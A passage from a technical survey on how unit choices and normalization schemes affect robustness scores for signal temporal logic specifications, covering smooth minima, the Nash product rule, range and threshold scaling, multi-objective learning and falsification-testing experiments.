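The smooth minimum is an older replacement. For margins m₁ to mₙ it is

−(1/β) ln(e^(−βm₁) + … + e^(−βmₙ)),

where a larger β gives a closer approximation to the minimum. It has a gradient everywhere, which suits optimization methods, and it remains in use: *ScanSTL* (2026), which describes software for computing robustness in parallel, includes it alongside the exact version.

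An exponent must be a pure number, so if the margins are in metres, β has units of inverse metres. Setting β to 10 without a unit hides this. For n margins, the score differs from the true minimum by at most ln(n)/β. With two margins and β = 10, that bound is 0.069, which is 7 centimetres if the margins are in metres and 69 metres if they are in kilometres. The error also makes the score unsound. With β = 10, two margins of 0.05 give a score of −0.019, although both requirements hold.

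Using a single β for margins in different units treats one metre as equal to one metre per second, just as the minimum does. With β = 1, (1, 4) scores 0.95 and (2, 2) scores 1.31. If a change of unit multiplies the first margin by four, the pairs become (4, 4) and (8, 2), which score 3.31 and 2.00, so the ranking reverses. Dividing all the original margins by ten while keeping β = 1 also reverses the ranking, since (0.1, 0.4) scores higher than (0.2, 0.2). A designer could avoid this by converting β whenever the unit changes, and could use a separate β for each requirement, but that amounts to choosing the scale factors by hand.

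### An experiment with three operators

Varnai and Dimarogonas compared the minimum, the arithmetic-geometric mean and their own operator (with ν = 3) on a simulated robot that moves in a plane at a speed of at most 1. The robot starts midway between two circular regions of radius 0.2. From every moment in the first six seconds, it must visit each region within the next four seconds. The learning algorithm tries random variations of a controller and shifts towards those with the lowest combination of energy use and a penalty for negative robustness.

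The task has two candidate solutions, but one is infeasible because the robot would have to cover a distance of 1.11 in about one second. Varnai and Dimarogonas ran each operator 75 times, 25 each with no, weak and strong guidance towards the feasible solution. The table gives the share of runs that found a feasible solution.

| Operator | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
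| Minimum | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | 48% | 28% | 92% |
| New operator | 60% | 100% | 100% |

Among successful runs, the new operator satisfied the specification 20 to 25 percent faster than the minimum. This comparison is fair for runs with guidance, because both operators succeeded in all of them. Without guidance, the minimum succeeded in 21 runs and the new operator in 15, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. Varnai and Dimarogonas suggest that the arithmetic-geometric mean did badly because its value jumps when a requirement becomes satisfied, which their learning algorithm handles poorly, and because it rewards large increases too much.

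Mehdipour and colleagues found an advantage for their arithmetic-geometric mean in a different test. They added random noise to the controls of a robot that had to visit two regions. With the noise, the controls that maximized the smooth minimum violated the specification in 58 percent of simulations, compared with 41 percent for those that raised the arithmetic-geometric mean.

Every predicate in both experiments concerned position, so all the margins had the same unit. The results are relevant to shadowing and resistance to noise, but they provide no evidence about mixed units.

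### Multiplying the margins

If all margins are positive, a designer can rank behaviours by the product of their margins. Multiplying one margin by 4 in every behaviour multiplies every product by 4, so the ranking stays the same. In the example above, (1, 4) and (2, 2) tie at 4, and after the change of unit they tie at 16.

For the car that has to drive faster than 20 m/s and keep a gap of more than 30 metres, the product is (v − 20)(60 − 2v), which peaks at v = 25. Recording speed in km/h multiplies this expression by 3.6 at every speed, and the peak stays where it is. The other rules give different best speeds in different units. (The smooth minimum here has β = 1, and the new operator has ν = 3.)

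| Units used | Minimum | New operator | Smooth minimum | Arithmetic-geometric mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m/s and metres | 26.67 | 26.43 | 26.44 | 24.75 | 25 |
| km/h and metres | 23.57 | 23.78 | 23.68 | 25.11 | 25 |
| m/s and centimetres | 29.95 | 29.93 | 29.92 | 24.50 | 25 |
| km/h and kilometres | 20.01 | 20.01 | 22.09 | just below 30 | 25 |

The new operator follows the minimum closely. The arithmetic-geometric mean stays near 25 while the margins are large numbers, because the 1 it adds to each margin then has little effect. With the gap in kilometres, the gap margin is at most 0.02, which is tiny compared with the added 1, so the score keeps rising until the car has almost no gap margin left.

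At the speed that maximizes the product of the two margins, a small change in speed raises one margin by the same percentage as it lowers the other. Here that speed is 25 m/s, where the speed margin is 5 m/s and the gap margin is 10 metres. Driving 0.05 m/s faster raises the speed margin by 1 percent and lowers the gap margin by 0.1 metres, also 1 percent. Because percentages have no units, this balance does not depend on the units used for either margin.

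A designer who considers the gap more important can raise its margin to a power. Squaring it moves the best speed to 23.33 m/s, again in any units. The exponents therefore express importance without depending on the choice of units.

The product also avoids shadowing. Adding the heated cabin made a range of driving speeds equally good under the minimum, but it multiplies the product by the same factor at every speed, so 25 m/s is still the best.

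The usual definition of scale-invariance requires a combined score to double when both margins double. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (2023), which applies the properties of Varnai and Dimarogonas to several logics, therefore lists a logic that adds scores as scale-invariant and one that multiplies them as not. A product fails because it quadruples, but taking its square root meets the requirement and leaves the ranking unchanged. A sum meets the requirement even though its ranking can reverse when one unit changes.

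### Where the product rule comes from

John Nash proposed the rule for bargaining, where two people must agree on one of a convex set of outcomes. The rule chooses the outcome that maximizes the product of their gains over what each would have without an agreement. It follows from four axioms. No other outcome may be better for both people than the chosen one, and the rule must treat them alike when their positions are symmetric. Removing outcomes that the rule would not have chosen must not affect its choice. Finally, rescaling either person's utility must not change the chosen outcome.

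*Nash's bargaining problem and the scale-invariant Hirsch citation index* (2023) gives a geometric argument that the product satisfies the last axiom. On a graph of the two gains, each outcome is the corner of a rectangle whose opposite corner is the origin, and the product is the rectangle's area. Stretching one axis by *k* and the other by *m* multiplies every area by *km*, so the same outcome still has the largest area.

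Later theorems show that few other rules have this property. Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, considered complete, continuous rankings of lists of positive numbers. They assumed that the ranking doesn't change when each position in the lists is rescaled independently, and that a list ranks higher if all its numbers are higher. Every such ranking orders the lists by the product of their numbers, each raised to a fixed power. These assumptions allow the powers to differ and some of them to be zero.

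Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, use a similar result to measure how much a group loses when its members act selfishly. They require positive gains over a baseline and assume the ranking of two outcomes depends only on those outcomes and at most one reference point. If the rule must also treat everyone alike, the powers are equal. In their example, tripling one player's payoffs leaves the players' behaviour unchanged but changes the loss measured with sums from 3/2 to 13/8, while the loss measured with products stays at 9/4. They point out that a whole family of rules, including the sum, qualifies if only common rescaling has to be harmless. Varnai and Dimarogonas impose this weaker condition.

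Endriss reports a characterization that relies partly on the Pigou–Dalton principle, under which moving utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one must not make the outcome worse. The principle applies less well to specifications, because moving "one unit" from a gap in metres to a speed in metres per second has no fixed meaning. Weymark and Tsui's assumptions do not require comparing amounts in different units.

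Researchers have also applied the rule to reinforcement learning. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the geometric mean of several expected rewards and notes that designers then do not have to tune the rewards' relative scales. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the product is the only rule for choosing policies that satisfies four axioms.

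The same advantage holds if the reward at each step is the product of positive margins. A change of unit then multiplies every reward by the same positive number, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The logarithm of the product is less safe because a change of unit adds a constant to the reward at every step. If episodes can differ in length, that constant can make longer or shorter episodes more attractive.

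### What the product rule gives up

The product fails when margins are negative. Two violated requirements with margins of −1 and −4 have the same product as two satisfied ones with margins of 1 and 4. If the car's required gap rises to 60 metres, no speed satisfies both requirements, and the product is positive only between 15 and 20 m/s, exactly where both fail. Replacing negative margins with 0 before multiplying prevents such errors but gives every violating behaviour a score of 0, so an agent that starts by violating the specification has no indication of how to improve.

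No extension can repair this completely. Weymark and Tsui proved that if the numbers can be negative as well as positive, the same assumptions allow only what they call strongly dictatorial rankings, which Nebel explains as rankings that compare options by one individual's utility and ignore everyone else's. For a specification, this would mean scoring one requirement and ignoring the rest. The result also affects "or" and "if, then", because formulas that use them can hold while one of their margins is negative. The product is therefore a rule for combining requirements that must all hold, and it applies only where they all do.

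Some newer operators use part of the idea. *Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures* (2024) replaces the minimum with a smooth function that combines a geometric mean with a power mean and always has the same sign as the minimum. This function is sound and smooth everywhere, so by the impossibility result above it cannot be idempotent. *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) uses a simplified version with a positive constant *c* that flattens the score near zero. The amount of flattening depends on the size of *c* relative to the margins, so units matter again.

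Another drawback is that the product depends on where zero lies. Endriss notes that adding a constant to one person's utility can change the ranking by products but never the ranking by sums. In a specification, a margin is zero when the requirement is met exactly at its threshold. Lowering the car's required gap from 30 to 28 metres raises the speed that maximizes the product from 25 to 25.5 m/s. Designers choose thresholds deliberately, so this dependence is easier to defend than dependence on units, and the minimum shares it. But a lenient threshold makes a margin large, and a given change in a large margin is a small percentage. The product is therefore less sensitive to requirements whose thresholds are easy to meet.

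The product also lacks the minimum's focus on the weakest requirement. Margins of 0.1 and 50 have a product of 5, which is higher than the product of 4 from margins of 2 and 2, even though the first behaviour is close to a violation. When a margin is very near zero, the product can instead give too much weight to small changes in it. Ng (1981), in *Bentham or Nash?*, objected that under the product rule a minute change for someone very badly off can outweigh enormous changes for others. Raising a margin from 0.001 to 0.002 metres doubles the product, as does raising another from 50 to 100, although a sensor might not detect the first change.

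A minimum of margins in one unit measures how far the readings can safely shift, but the product does not. For example, the car's product of 50 at 25 m/s is in metres times metres per second.

These theorems apply to scores that depend only on the margins. A designer who also supplies a reference amount for each quantity, such as its operating range, can divide each margin by that amount and still combine the results by taking their minimum. If each reference amount is converted to new units along with its margin, the ranking stays the same when the quantities are rescaled independently, even when some margins are negative.

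## Normalization schemes and the behaviour each one selects

A designer can scale a margin by a reference amount such as the range of the variable, the largest margin the system can reach, or the threshold in the requirement. The ratio of the reference amounts for two margins sets the exchange rate between those margins, just as the ratio of their units did, so a designer who normalizes still has to choose an exchange rate.

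### One car with three reference amounts

The car's speed v again ranges from 0 to 40 m/s and its gap, 90 − 2v, from 10 to 90 metres, with thresholds of 20 m/s and 30 metres. If the designer divides the speed margin by *s* and the gap margin by *g*, the minimum of the two peaks at

v = (60*s* + 20*g*) / (2*s* + *g*).

| Reference amount | *s* (m/s) | *g* (m) | Exchange rate (m per m/s) | Best speed (m/s) | Speed margin (m/s) | Gap margin (m) |
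|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of the variable | 40 | 80 | 2 | 25 | 5 | 10 |
| Largest attainable margin | 20 | 60 | 3 | 24 | 4 | 12 |
| Threshold | 20 | 30 | 1.5 | 25.71 | 5.71 | 8.57 |

These speeds stay the same whether the specification uses m/s, km/h or miles per hour. They lie within 2 m/s of each other, whereas the five sets of units in the earlier example gave speeds from 20.01 to 29.95 m/s. The choice of normalization scheme still matters, because the gap margin at 24 m/s is 40 percent larger than at 25.71 m/s.

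The reference amount determines which margins count as equally good. Dividing by the range makes an eighth of the speed range equal to an eighth of the gap range. Dividing by the largest attainable margin makes the best possible results on the two requirements equal. Dividing by the threshold expresses each margin as a percentage of its threshold, so the two margins are equal at 25.71 m/s, where the car exceeds both its required speed and its required gap by 29 percent.

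Range scaling selects the same speed as the product rule because the gap shrinks by a constant 2 metres for every extra m/s. The ratio of the gap range to the speed range therefore equals this rate. If the rate varied with speed, the two rules would generally select different speeds.

Threshold scaling needs no information beyond the specification, but it fails when a threshold is zero. Its result also depends on where the unit's zero lies. If the cabin must be warmer than 18 °C and is at 22 °C, the scaled margin is 4/18, or 0.22. In Fahrenheit it is 7.2/64.4, or 0.11. Scaling by a range or a largest margin avoids this problem because both are differences between two readings, which don't change when the zero moves.

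### Ranges inside a formula

Mehdipour and colleagues use range scaling for their arithmetic-geometric mean. They map each signal linearly onto the interval from −1 to 1 and define the margin as half the difference between the scaled signal and the scaled threshold. This equals the original margin divided by the signal's range.

In their example, a robot's position, which ranges from 0 to 10, must exceed 5, and its battery level, which ranges from 0 to 100 percent, must exceed 30. At position 6 the position margin is 1, so the classical robustness is 1 for every battery level from 31 to 100 percent. They conclude that normalization is essential in practice.

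Dividing by the ranges reduces the position margin to 0.1, which equals the scaled battery margin at a battery level of 40 percent. If the designer keeps the minimum, the battery level now affects the score between 30 and 40 percent instead of only between 30 and 31. Above 40 percent it still has no effect, because scaling does not remove shadowing. The arithmetic-geometric mean still changes above 40 percent. With scaled margins, it rises from 0.054 at a battery level of 31 percent to 0.367 at 100 percent.

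The exchange rate here is 10 percentage points of battery per unit of position. It comes from the length of the track and the convention of expressing battery charge as a percentage. It does not depend on how far the robot can travel on 10 percent of its charge, which a designer would probably want to consider.

In *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models*, Peltomäki and Porres (2025) combine the margins first and then scale the result. They train a neural network to predict the robustness a test input will produce, and they want scores between 0 and 1 because normalized data help such networks learn. The user has to supply the range of every signal.

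From these ranges they derive the range of possible margins for each predicate. If speed lies between 0 and 120, the margin of "speed below 50" lies between −70 and 50. They then calculate the classical robustness, find the predicate that supplied it, and divide the robustness by the top of that predicate's margin range. Any score of zero or less becomes 0. They carry a range through the formula alongside the score and call it the effective range. For "and", "always", "eventually" and "until", it is the range of whichever part supplied the score, while "not" swaps the two ends of the range and changes their signs.

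In one example, either the speed must stay below 50 for the first 10 time units or the engine must exceed 2,700 revolutions per minute at some point in the first 30. The engine can reach 4,800, so its largest margin is 2,100. In one run the speed peaks at 5 and the engine at 1,000, which gives margins of 45 and −1,700. The "or" takes the larger margin, 45. Dividing it by 2,100, the top of the smallest interval that covers both ranges, gives 0.02 and suggests the run nearly violated the requirement. Dividing it by the speed predicate's own maximum of 50 gives 0.9, which is more reasonable.

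But the minimum or maximum still compares raw margins, so the choice of units still determines which predicate supplies the score. Suppose the engine peaks at 2,746 revolutions per minute instead of 1,000. Its margin is now 46, just above the speed's 45, so the engine supplies the score. The score falls from 0.9 to 46/2,100, or 0.02, even though the run now satisfies the requirement in two ways instead of one.

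The car shows the same weakness. In m/s and metres, the speed margin determines the score up to 26.67 m/s, where the scaled score reaches 0.33. Just above that speed, the gap margin determines the score, which drops to 0.11. In km/h and metres, the switch happens at 23.57 m/s, and the score peaks there. The final score has no unit, but it still peaks at the same speeds as the raw minimum.

Dividing each margin by its own maximum before combining them would avoid both problems. The run with the faster engine would get 0.9, and the car's best speed would be 24 m/s whichever units were used. Peltomäki and Porres evaluate their testing algorithm as a whole and do not compare scaled with unscaled robustness in any of their six research questions.

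### Squashing every margin with the same function

A designer who does not know the ranges can instead apply a function that compresses large numbers. In *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (2022), Bortolussi, Gallo and colleagues use the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which barely changes small numbers and brings large ones close to 1 or −1. They train a model to predict a formula's robustness from the robustness of other formulas.

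The simulated signals mostly stay between −3 and 3, so the requirements "x is at least 10" and "x is at least 10 million" both fail almost every time. Their margins differ by a factor of about a million, but after squashing, both margins are close to −1.

With three-dimensional signals, squashing reduced the median relative error from 0.045 to 0.006. These figures overstate the benefit somewhat, because the two models predict different quantities and one is bounded. Accuracy in predicting the sign is a fairer comparison, and squashing improved that too, although it exceeded 96 percent with or without squashing.

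Squashing does not bring the same success when a minimum chooses the behaviour. For any increasing function *f*, min(*f*(a), *f*(b)) = *f*(min(a, b)). The same holds for the maximum, and therefore for "or" and for time windows. It also holds for "not" if *f*(−a) = −*f*(a), which is true of tanh. Squashing every margin therefore gives the same result as squashing the final robustness, and the ranking of trajectories does not change. The car's best speed is still 26.67 m/s when the specification uses m/s and metres, and 23.57 m/s when it uses km/h and metres.

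Learning may even become harder. At 25 m/s the car's squashed robustness is 0.99991, and at the best speed it is 0.999997. A learner would have to detect a difference of less than one part in ten thousand.

Squashing changes the result when a method adds or averages the scores. With raw margins in m/s and metres, a car that maximizes the sum of its margins stands still. The sum of the squashed margins peaks at 26.55 m/s, because a very large gap margin no longer makes up for a violated speed requirement. The unit still matters, since measuring speed in km/h moves the peak to 23.62 m/s.

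Squashing also changes averages over episodes. The erratic policy described earlier, which scores +10 in four runs out of ten and −1 in the rest, has a higher raw average than the steady policy that always scores +1. After squashing, the erratic policy averages −0.06 and the steady one 0.76, so the learner now favours the policy that always satisfies the specification. But if those scores are in metres and the designer switches to kilometres, they become so small that tanh barely changes them, and the erratic policy again has the higher average. Squashing introduces this dependence on units, since rescaling all raw robustness scores by the same positive factor cannot change which policy has the higher average.

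To avoid this, a designer can divide each margin by a reference amount before squashing it, but must then choose that amount again. When Bortolussi and colleagues apply their predictor to signals from other systems, they subtract each variable's mean and use its standard deviation as the reference amount. For the car, this gives 25 m/s whatever speeds the data contain, because the gap's standard deviation is always twice the speed's. In other systems, a quantity that a controller holds nearly constant has a small standard deviation and hence a large scaled margin, so it would tend not to determine the minimum.

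### Predicted chances instead of distances

Scoring each predicate by a probability avoids comparing metres with metres per second, because probabilities have no units. Lin, Li and Althoff (2022) do this for German motorway rules in *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates*. Their score depends on how likely a predicate is to keep its current truth value over the next 1.5 seconds.

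To estimate this probability, they generate 1,000 possible trajectories for the car and combine them with the recorded movements of the surrounding vehicles. At each time step they calculate the share of trajectories in which the predicate keeps its truth value, then average these shares. This is too slow to use on the road, so they train a regression model that approximates the result in less than 5 milliseconds.

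A metre of gap is now valued by how much it raises the probability that the gap stays large enough. That value depends on how fast the cars are approaching each other, which a fixed exchange rate cannot reflect. It also depends on which trajectories the designer considers possible. Lin and colleagues draw final speeds from a range within 17.25 m/s of the current speed, and a narrower range would generally produce different probabilities.

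They then rescale the probabilities. For a predicate that currently holds, the score is

(*P* − *P*min) / (*P*max − *P*min),

where *P*min and *P*max are the lowest and highest probabilities in a set of recorded traffic situations. A predicate that currently fails gets a negative score from a similar formula with its own limits.

This step makes the score depend on ranges again. In Lin and colleagues' data, the probability runs from 0.196 to 1 when "keeps a safe distance" holds, but only from 0.387 to 0.415 when "brakes abruptly" holds. One percentage point of probability therefore changes the score by 0.012 for the first predicate and by 0.35 for the second, about 28 times as much. This extra sensitivity comes from the narrow range in the recordings, and Lin and colleagues do not argue that abrupt braking deserves it.

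The new method avoids fixed constants because an earlier distance-based method divided each margin by a constant large enough to cover rare situations, which kept its scores close to zero in ordinary traffic. For the predicate that two vehicles share a lane, the earlier scores covered 0.47 of the 2 points between −1 and 1, while the new scores covered 1.96. When scores are combined by taking their minimum and all the requirements hold, such small scores tend to decide the result.

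Lin and colleagues also added robustness to the objective of a trajectory planner and tested it on 100 recorded motorway scenarios. With the new measure, 88.23 percent of the planned trajectories had higher robustness than the human driver's, compared with 53.95 percent for the distance-based measure. The average improvement was similar, at 51.84 and 48.08 percent. Each planner was apparently scored with its own measure, so the percentages do not show which planner obeyed the rules more often. The measures also differ in whether they consider factors such as relative speed, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of scaling.

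### Scaling between the best and worst attainable values

In multi-objective optimization, designers often scale the objectives themselves instead of the margins. This requires a nadir point as well as the ideal point. The nadir combines each objective's worst value among Pareto-optimal behaviours. A scaled objective is 0 at the nadir and 1 at the ideal. Finding the exact nadir requires knowing the whole Pareto-optimal set, so designers usually estimate it.

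Every speed from 0 to 40 m/s is Pareto-optimal for the car, so the nadir is a speed of 0 with a gap of 10 metres, while the ideal is 40 m/s with 90 metres. The weighted worst case measured from the ideal point is known as the weighted Tchebycheff objective, and the best behaviour minimizes it. With a weight of *w* on speed and 1 − *w* on the gap, that is the larger of

*w*(1 − v/40) and (1 − *w*)v/40.

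The two are equal at v = 40*w*, which is the best speed. The weight has a clear meaning here and does not depend on units. (Some temporal logics let designers write weights into the formula, as a later section describes.)

With equal weights, the Tchebycheff objective selects 20 m/s, where the speed margin is zero. Range scaling used the same ranges of 40 m/s and 80 metres but selected 25 m/s, because it measured from the thresholds, which the Tchebycheff objective does not use. The Tchebycheff objective selects a speed that satisfies the specification only if the weight on speed is strictly between 0.5 and 0.75, so a designer who chooses equal weights as the neutral option would just miss that interval.

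Murillo-González and colleagues use a smooth version of this objective. They scale each return, the total reward an agent collects for one objective, between the lowest and highest values seen so far in training. They then maximize

−μ log Σ exp(*w*ᵢ(*z*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ)/μ),

where *r*ᵢ is the scaled return, *z*ᵢ is the ideal value and μ controls the smoothing. This is the smooth minimum from the previous section, with μ in the place of 1/β. Because the scaled returns are pure numbers, μ is one too, and changing a unit no longer changes the amount of smoothing.

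In experiments with a robot that searches for objects while limiting its exposure, μ had the expected effect. The performance measure was hypervolume, the volume of outcomes that a set of solutions matches or beats on every objective. With μ = 0.01, the smooth objective reached 0.125, close to the 0.122 of the exact Tchebycheff objective. With μ = 10, it reached 0.200, close to the 0.199 of a weighted sum. The proposed method, which adjusts μ during training, reached 0.291. Since the weighted-sum baseline also normalized its rewards, these results do not show how much normalization contributed.

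Setting the ideal value above 1 for every objective ensures that no policy can reach it. This doesn't affect the car's behaviour when the weights are equal, but it changes the effect of unequal weights. For example, a weight of 0.625 on speed selects 25 m/s if the ideal value is 1, but 30 m/s, where the gap margin is zero, if the ideal value is 1.5.

### Factors set by hand

Designers can also choose a divisor for each objective from a rough idea of its size. In *MOON-RL*, Artomov, Massoudi and Schiffmann (2026) do this when they use reinforcement learning to design actuators that combine an electric motor with a gearbox. After looking at 100 random feasible designs, they chose to divide cost by 0.1, excess torque by 0.2 and the safety factor by 20. They say the calibration is deliberately crude, since a designer starting a project knows little more than a few feasible designs.

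Even that much information can take many evaluations to collect. In one problem, only 0.22 percent of random designs are feasible, so finding 100 feasible ones would take about 45,000 evaluations. The budget for a whole optimization run is 300,000 evaluations.

These factors encode a kind of preference, because the divisor for cost determines how much deviation in cost the search tolerates. Artomov and colleagues say instead that the factors only normalize the numbers and do not encode preferences or weights. In their method, a user specifies a target, and the reward grows with progress in its direction and shrinks with the distance *d* from the straight line towards it, by a factor of exp(−*d*²). They measure both after scaling. If the line runs along the torque axis and cost is divided by 0.1, a design whose cost is off by 0.1 has *d* = 1 and keeps 37 percent of its reward. Dividing cost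 by 0.2 would give *d* = 0.5, and the design would keep 78 percent.

The paper applies the same scaling factors to every algorithm it compares, and describes the comparison as fair for that reason. The factors still affect which solutions count, because the comparison covers only solutions within a scaled distance of 1 from a reference line. Without that restriction, rescaling an objective would not change a ranking by hypervolume, since it would multiply every hypervolume by the same number.

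### How an unused option changes the choice

Normalizing by a range removes the effect of the unit but makes the result depend on the range. Suppose the robot in Mehdipour and colleagues' example moves to a hall where its position can range from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10. The requirements and the robot's position of 6 stay the same, but its scaled position margin falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and under the minimum the battery again matters only between 30 and 31 percent. Both ranges are now 100, so scaling divides both margins by the same number and doesn't affect the choice.

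A single extreme option can have a similar effect. Suppose the car could also park and let the other car drive away until it leaves radar range at 250 metres. Parking violates the speed requirement, and none of the rules below selects it. But it raises the largest possible gap from 90 to 250 metres, which changes the speed that several of those rules select.

| Rule | Best speed without parking (m/s) | Best speed with parking (m/s) |
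|---|---|---|
| Margin divided by range | 25 | 22.5 |
| Margin divided by largest attainable margin | 24 | 21.54 |
| Margin divided by threshold | 25.71 | 25.71 |
| Tchebycheff, scaled from nadir to ideal, equal weights | 20 | 10 |
| Product of the margins | 25 | 25 |

The Tchebycheff objective changes most because parking both widens the range of the gap and moves the ideal gap farther away. The product does not change, which is consistent with Nash's axiom about unchosen options.

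Excluding behaviours that violate the specification helps only partly. Among the speeds that satisfy it, the largest margins are 10 m/s for speed and 20 metres for the gap. Dividing by these makes 25 m/s the best speed, whether or not the car can park. But suppose a quiet side road lets the car drive at 20.5 m/s with a gap of 230 metres. This satisfies both requirements and raises the largest gap margin to 200 metres. The best speed on the main road then falls to 20.91 m/s, even though the car still doesn't take the side road, where its scaled speed margin would be 0.05 instead of 0.09.

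A range declared in advance avoids this because new options do not change it, but the designer has to choose where it ends. The gap range could end at 90 metres, the largest gap in this traffic, or at 250 metres, the most the radar can measure. With a speed range of 40 m/s and a gap range of 0 to 250 metres, the best speed is 22.42 m/s.

Reference amounts are easier to defend when they reflect what a difference means. If the speedometer is typically off by 0.5 m/s and the radar by 2 metres, dividing each margin by its typical error gives a best speed of 23.33 m/s. Both margins then equal 6.67 typical errors, and neither parking nor the side road affects the result. This suits a designer who worries about faulty measurements, but comfort or travel time would require other reference amounts.

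### Ranges that move during training

A learning agent often starts without knowing the best and worst attainable values, so some methods estimate them during training. *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to allocate a simulated city's resources according to the user's weights. Its objectives are never negative, so it fixes the worst value at zero. It uses the highest reward so far as both the best value and the ideal point in a smooth Tchebycheff objective.

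To see how this affects the target, suppose the car's speed v and its gap are each divided by their own largest value so far, and the learner maximizes the smaller of the two results.

| Speeds tried so far (m/s) | Highest speed (m/s) | Largest gap (m) | Best speed under the current scaling (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 20 | 70 | 16.36 |
| 10 to 40 | 40 | 70 | 24.00 |
| 0 to 40 | 40 | 90 | 21.18 |

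The best speed rises and then falls, although neither the car nor the user's preferences have changed. The reward for a given behaviour changes too. Driving at 16.36 m/s earns 0.82 at first but 0.41 once the car has reached 40 m/s, so the learner's earlier estimate of that speed's value is out of date.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that discovering a new ideal point may destabilize training, but say that the agent learns the optimal behaviour after many steps. That is plausible if the agent explores widely enough for the estimates to settle. An agent that never discovers the extremes will keep optimizing with the wrong exchange rate. A running maximum also never decreases, so one faulty reading of 250 metres would have the same lasting effect on the scale as a real option to park. Using a high percentile instead of the maximum would limit the damage, and fixing the ranges before the main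 training begins would keep the objective from changing during it.

Their results do not separate this effect from others. Performance varied more between runs on problems whose rewards contain sudden spikes than on a smooth baseline problem. They attribute this to large jumps between neighbouring solutions, which are hard to predict from a smoothly varying weight. A spike would also make the running maximum jump, and they do not compare moving ideal points with fixed ones.

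Murillo-González and colleagues use running estimates for both the lowest and the highest return, so their scale can change at either end. They also standardize each objective's learning signal within every batch of data, which limits the influence of scale on individual updates. (A later section covers methods that divide rewards by their variance.)

Putting objectives on a common scale does not guarantee that an agent will follow the weights. Jiang and colleagues tested this with an ordering score, which measures whether an objective's value rises with its weight. The score depends only on the order of the values, so units cannot affect it. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0.5 means no correlation. On one problem with 100 types of demand, the agent with the highest hypervolume had an ordering score of 0.54, while a simpler agent with less than a quarter of that hypervolume scored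 0.82. The first agent found much better solutions overall, but raising an objective's weight had almost no consistent effect on that objective's value.

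## Controlled rescaling experiments in automated testing

When proving a system correct is impractical, engineers use falsification, the search for inputs that violate a specification. *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Zhang, Ernst and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a modern car, which can contain 100 million lines of code as well as parts from outside suppliers.

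A falsification tool only has to run the system or a simulation of it. It runs an input, such as 30 seconds of throttle and brake commands, calculates the robustness of the resulting trajectory, and uses that value to choose the next input. Negative robustness means the tool has found a violation, so it searches for inputs that lower the same number a learning agent is trained to raise.

A researcher can isolate the effect of units by multiplying one output of a simulation by a constant and multiplying the thresholds for that output by the same constant. The same inputs still violate the specification, and only the robustness values change. If the testing tool then finds violations more or less often, the cause is either the change of unit or chance. Experiments on learning agents are harder to interpret because a change of unit can also change which behaviour is best.

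### Fifteen specifications in several units

Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) ran a controlled rescaling experiment to study what they call the scale problem, in which one quantity masks another because their values differ greatly in size.

The experiments tested Breach, an established falsification tool, with the CMA-ES search method. CMA-ES draws a batch of inputs from a bell-shaped distribution, keeps those with the lowest robustness, and adjusts the distribution to fit them.

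Zhang and colleagues used 15 specifications in three groups of five, with only one threshold differing within each group. They multiplied one output of each simulation by each of four factors, including 1, which gave 60 versions. They ran 30 searches on each version, with a limit of 600 seconds per search.

One specification requires a simulated car to keep its speed below 134 and its engine below 4,780 revolutions per minute (rpm) for 30 seconds. For each factor applied to the car's speed, the table shows how many of the 30 searches found a violation. The bandit method is Zhang and colleagues' own alternative, described below.

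| Factor on speed | 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | 30 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Bandit method | 29 | 27 | 29 | 27 |

The simulated engine cannot exceed its limit, so a search can succeed only by making the car exceed the speed limit. Suppose the speed peaks at 120 in one test and the engine at 4,700 rpm. The margins are 14 and 80. The robustness is the smaller margin, 14, so the search correctly tries to make the car go faster.

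Multiplying the speed by 10 raises its margin to 140, so the engine's margin of 80 now sets the robustness, and going slightly faster no longer lowers it. The engine masks the speed until the car exceeds 126. With a factor of 1,000, it masks the speed until the car is within 0.08 of the speed limit. With a factor of 0.01, the speed margin is only 0.14, so the speed sets the robustness unless the engine is within 0.14 rpm of its limit.

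In the original units, the engine would start to mask a speed of 120 once it reached 4,766 rpm. Some searches presumably reach such engine speeds and get stuck there, which would explain why about half succeed.

### Results for the other specifications

The effect was not limited to this specification. The next table gives the average number of successes out of 30 for each group.

| Group and rescaled output | Factor | Breach | Bandit method |
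|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on speed and engine speed (speed) | 0.01 | 29.6 | 29.4 |
| | 1 | 11.2 | 28.0 |
| | 10 | 0.4 | 27.6 |
| | 1,000 | 0.2 | 28.0 |
| Minimum speed in third gear (speed) | 0.01 | 30.0 | 29.4 |
| | 1 | 20.2 | 29.2 |
| | 10 | 15.4 | 28.2 |
| | 1,000 | 19.8 | 29.4 |
| Limit on fuel-mixture error (error) | 1 | 14.4 | 16.4 |
| | 10 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| | 100 | 5.2 | 17.0 |
| | 1,000 | 4.8 | 15.0 |

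The second group has the form "if the car is in third gear, its speed exceeds a limit". The car violates this if its speed is below the limit while it is in third gear. Suppose the limit is 20 and the part "not in third gear" scores 1 while the car is in second gear. A car that passes through second gear at a speed of 15 scores 1 at that moment. If its lowest speed in third gear is 25, its lowest score in that gear is 5.

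The robustness of the whole run is therefore 1, and lowering the speed in third gear from 25 to 23 does not change it. Dividing speeds by 100 reduces the third-gear score to 0.05, so the search can then follow that speed. This probably explains why all the searches succeeded with a factor of 0.01, but not why Breach did better with a factor of 1,000 than with 10.

The third group concerns the error in an engine's air-fuel mixture, expressed as a fraction of the target value. This fraction has no unit, but its scale is still arbitrary. Multiplying it by 100 to convert it to a percentage cut Breach's average from 14.4 successes to 5.2.

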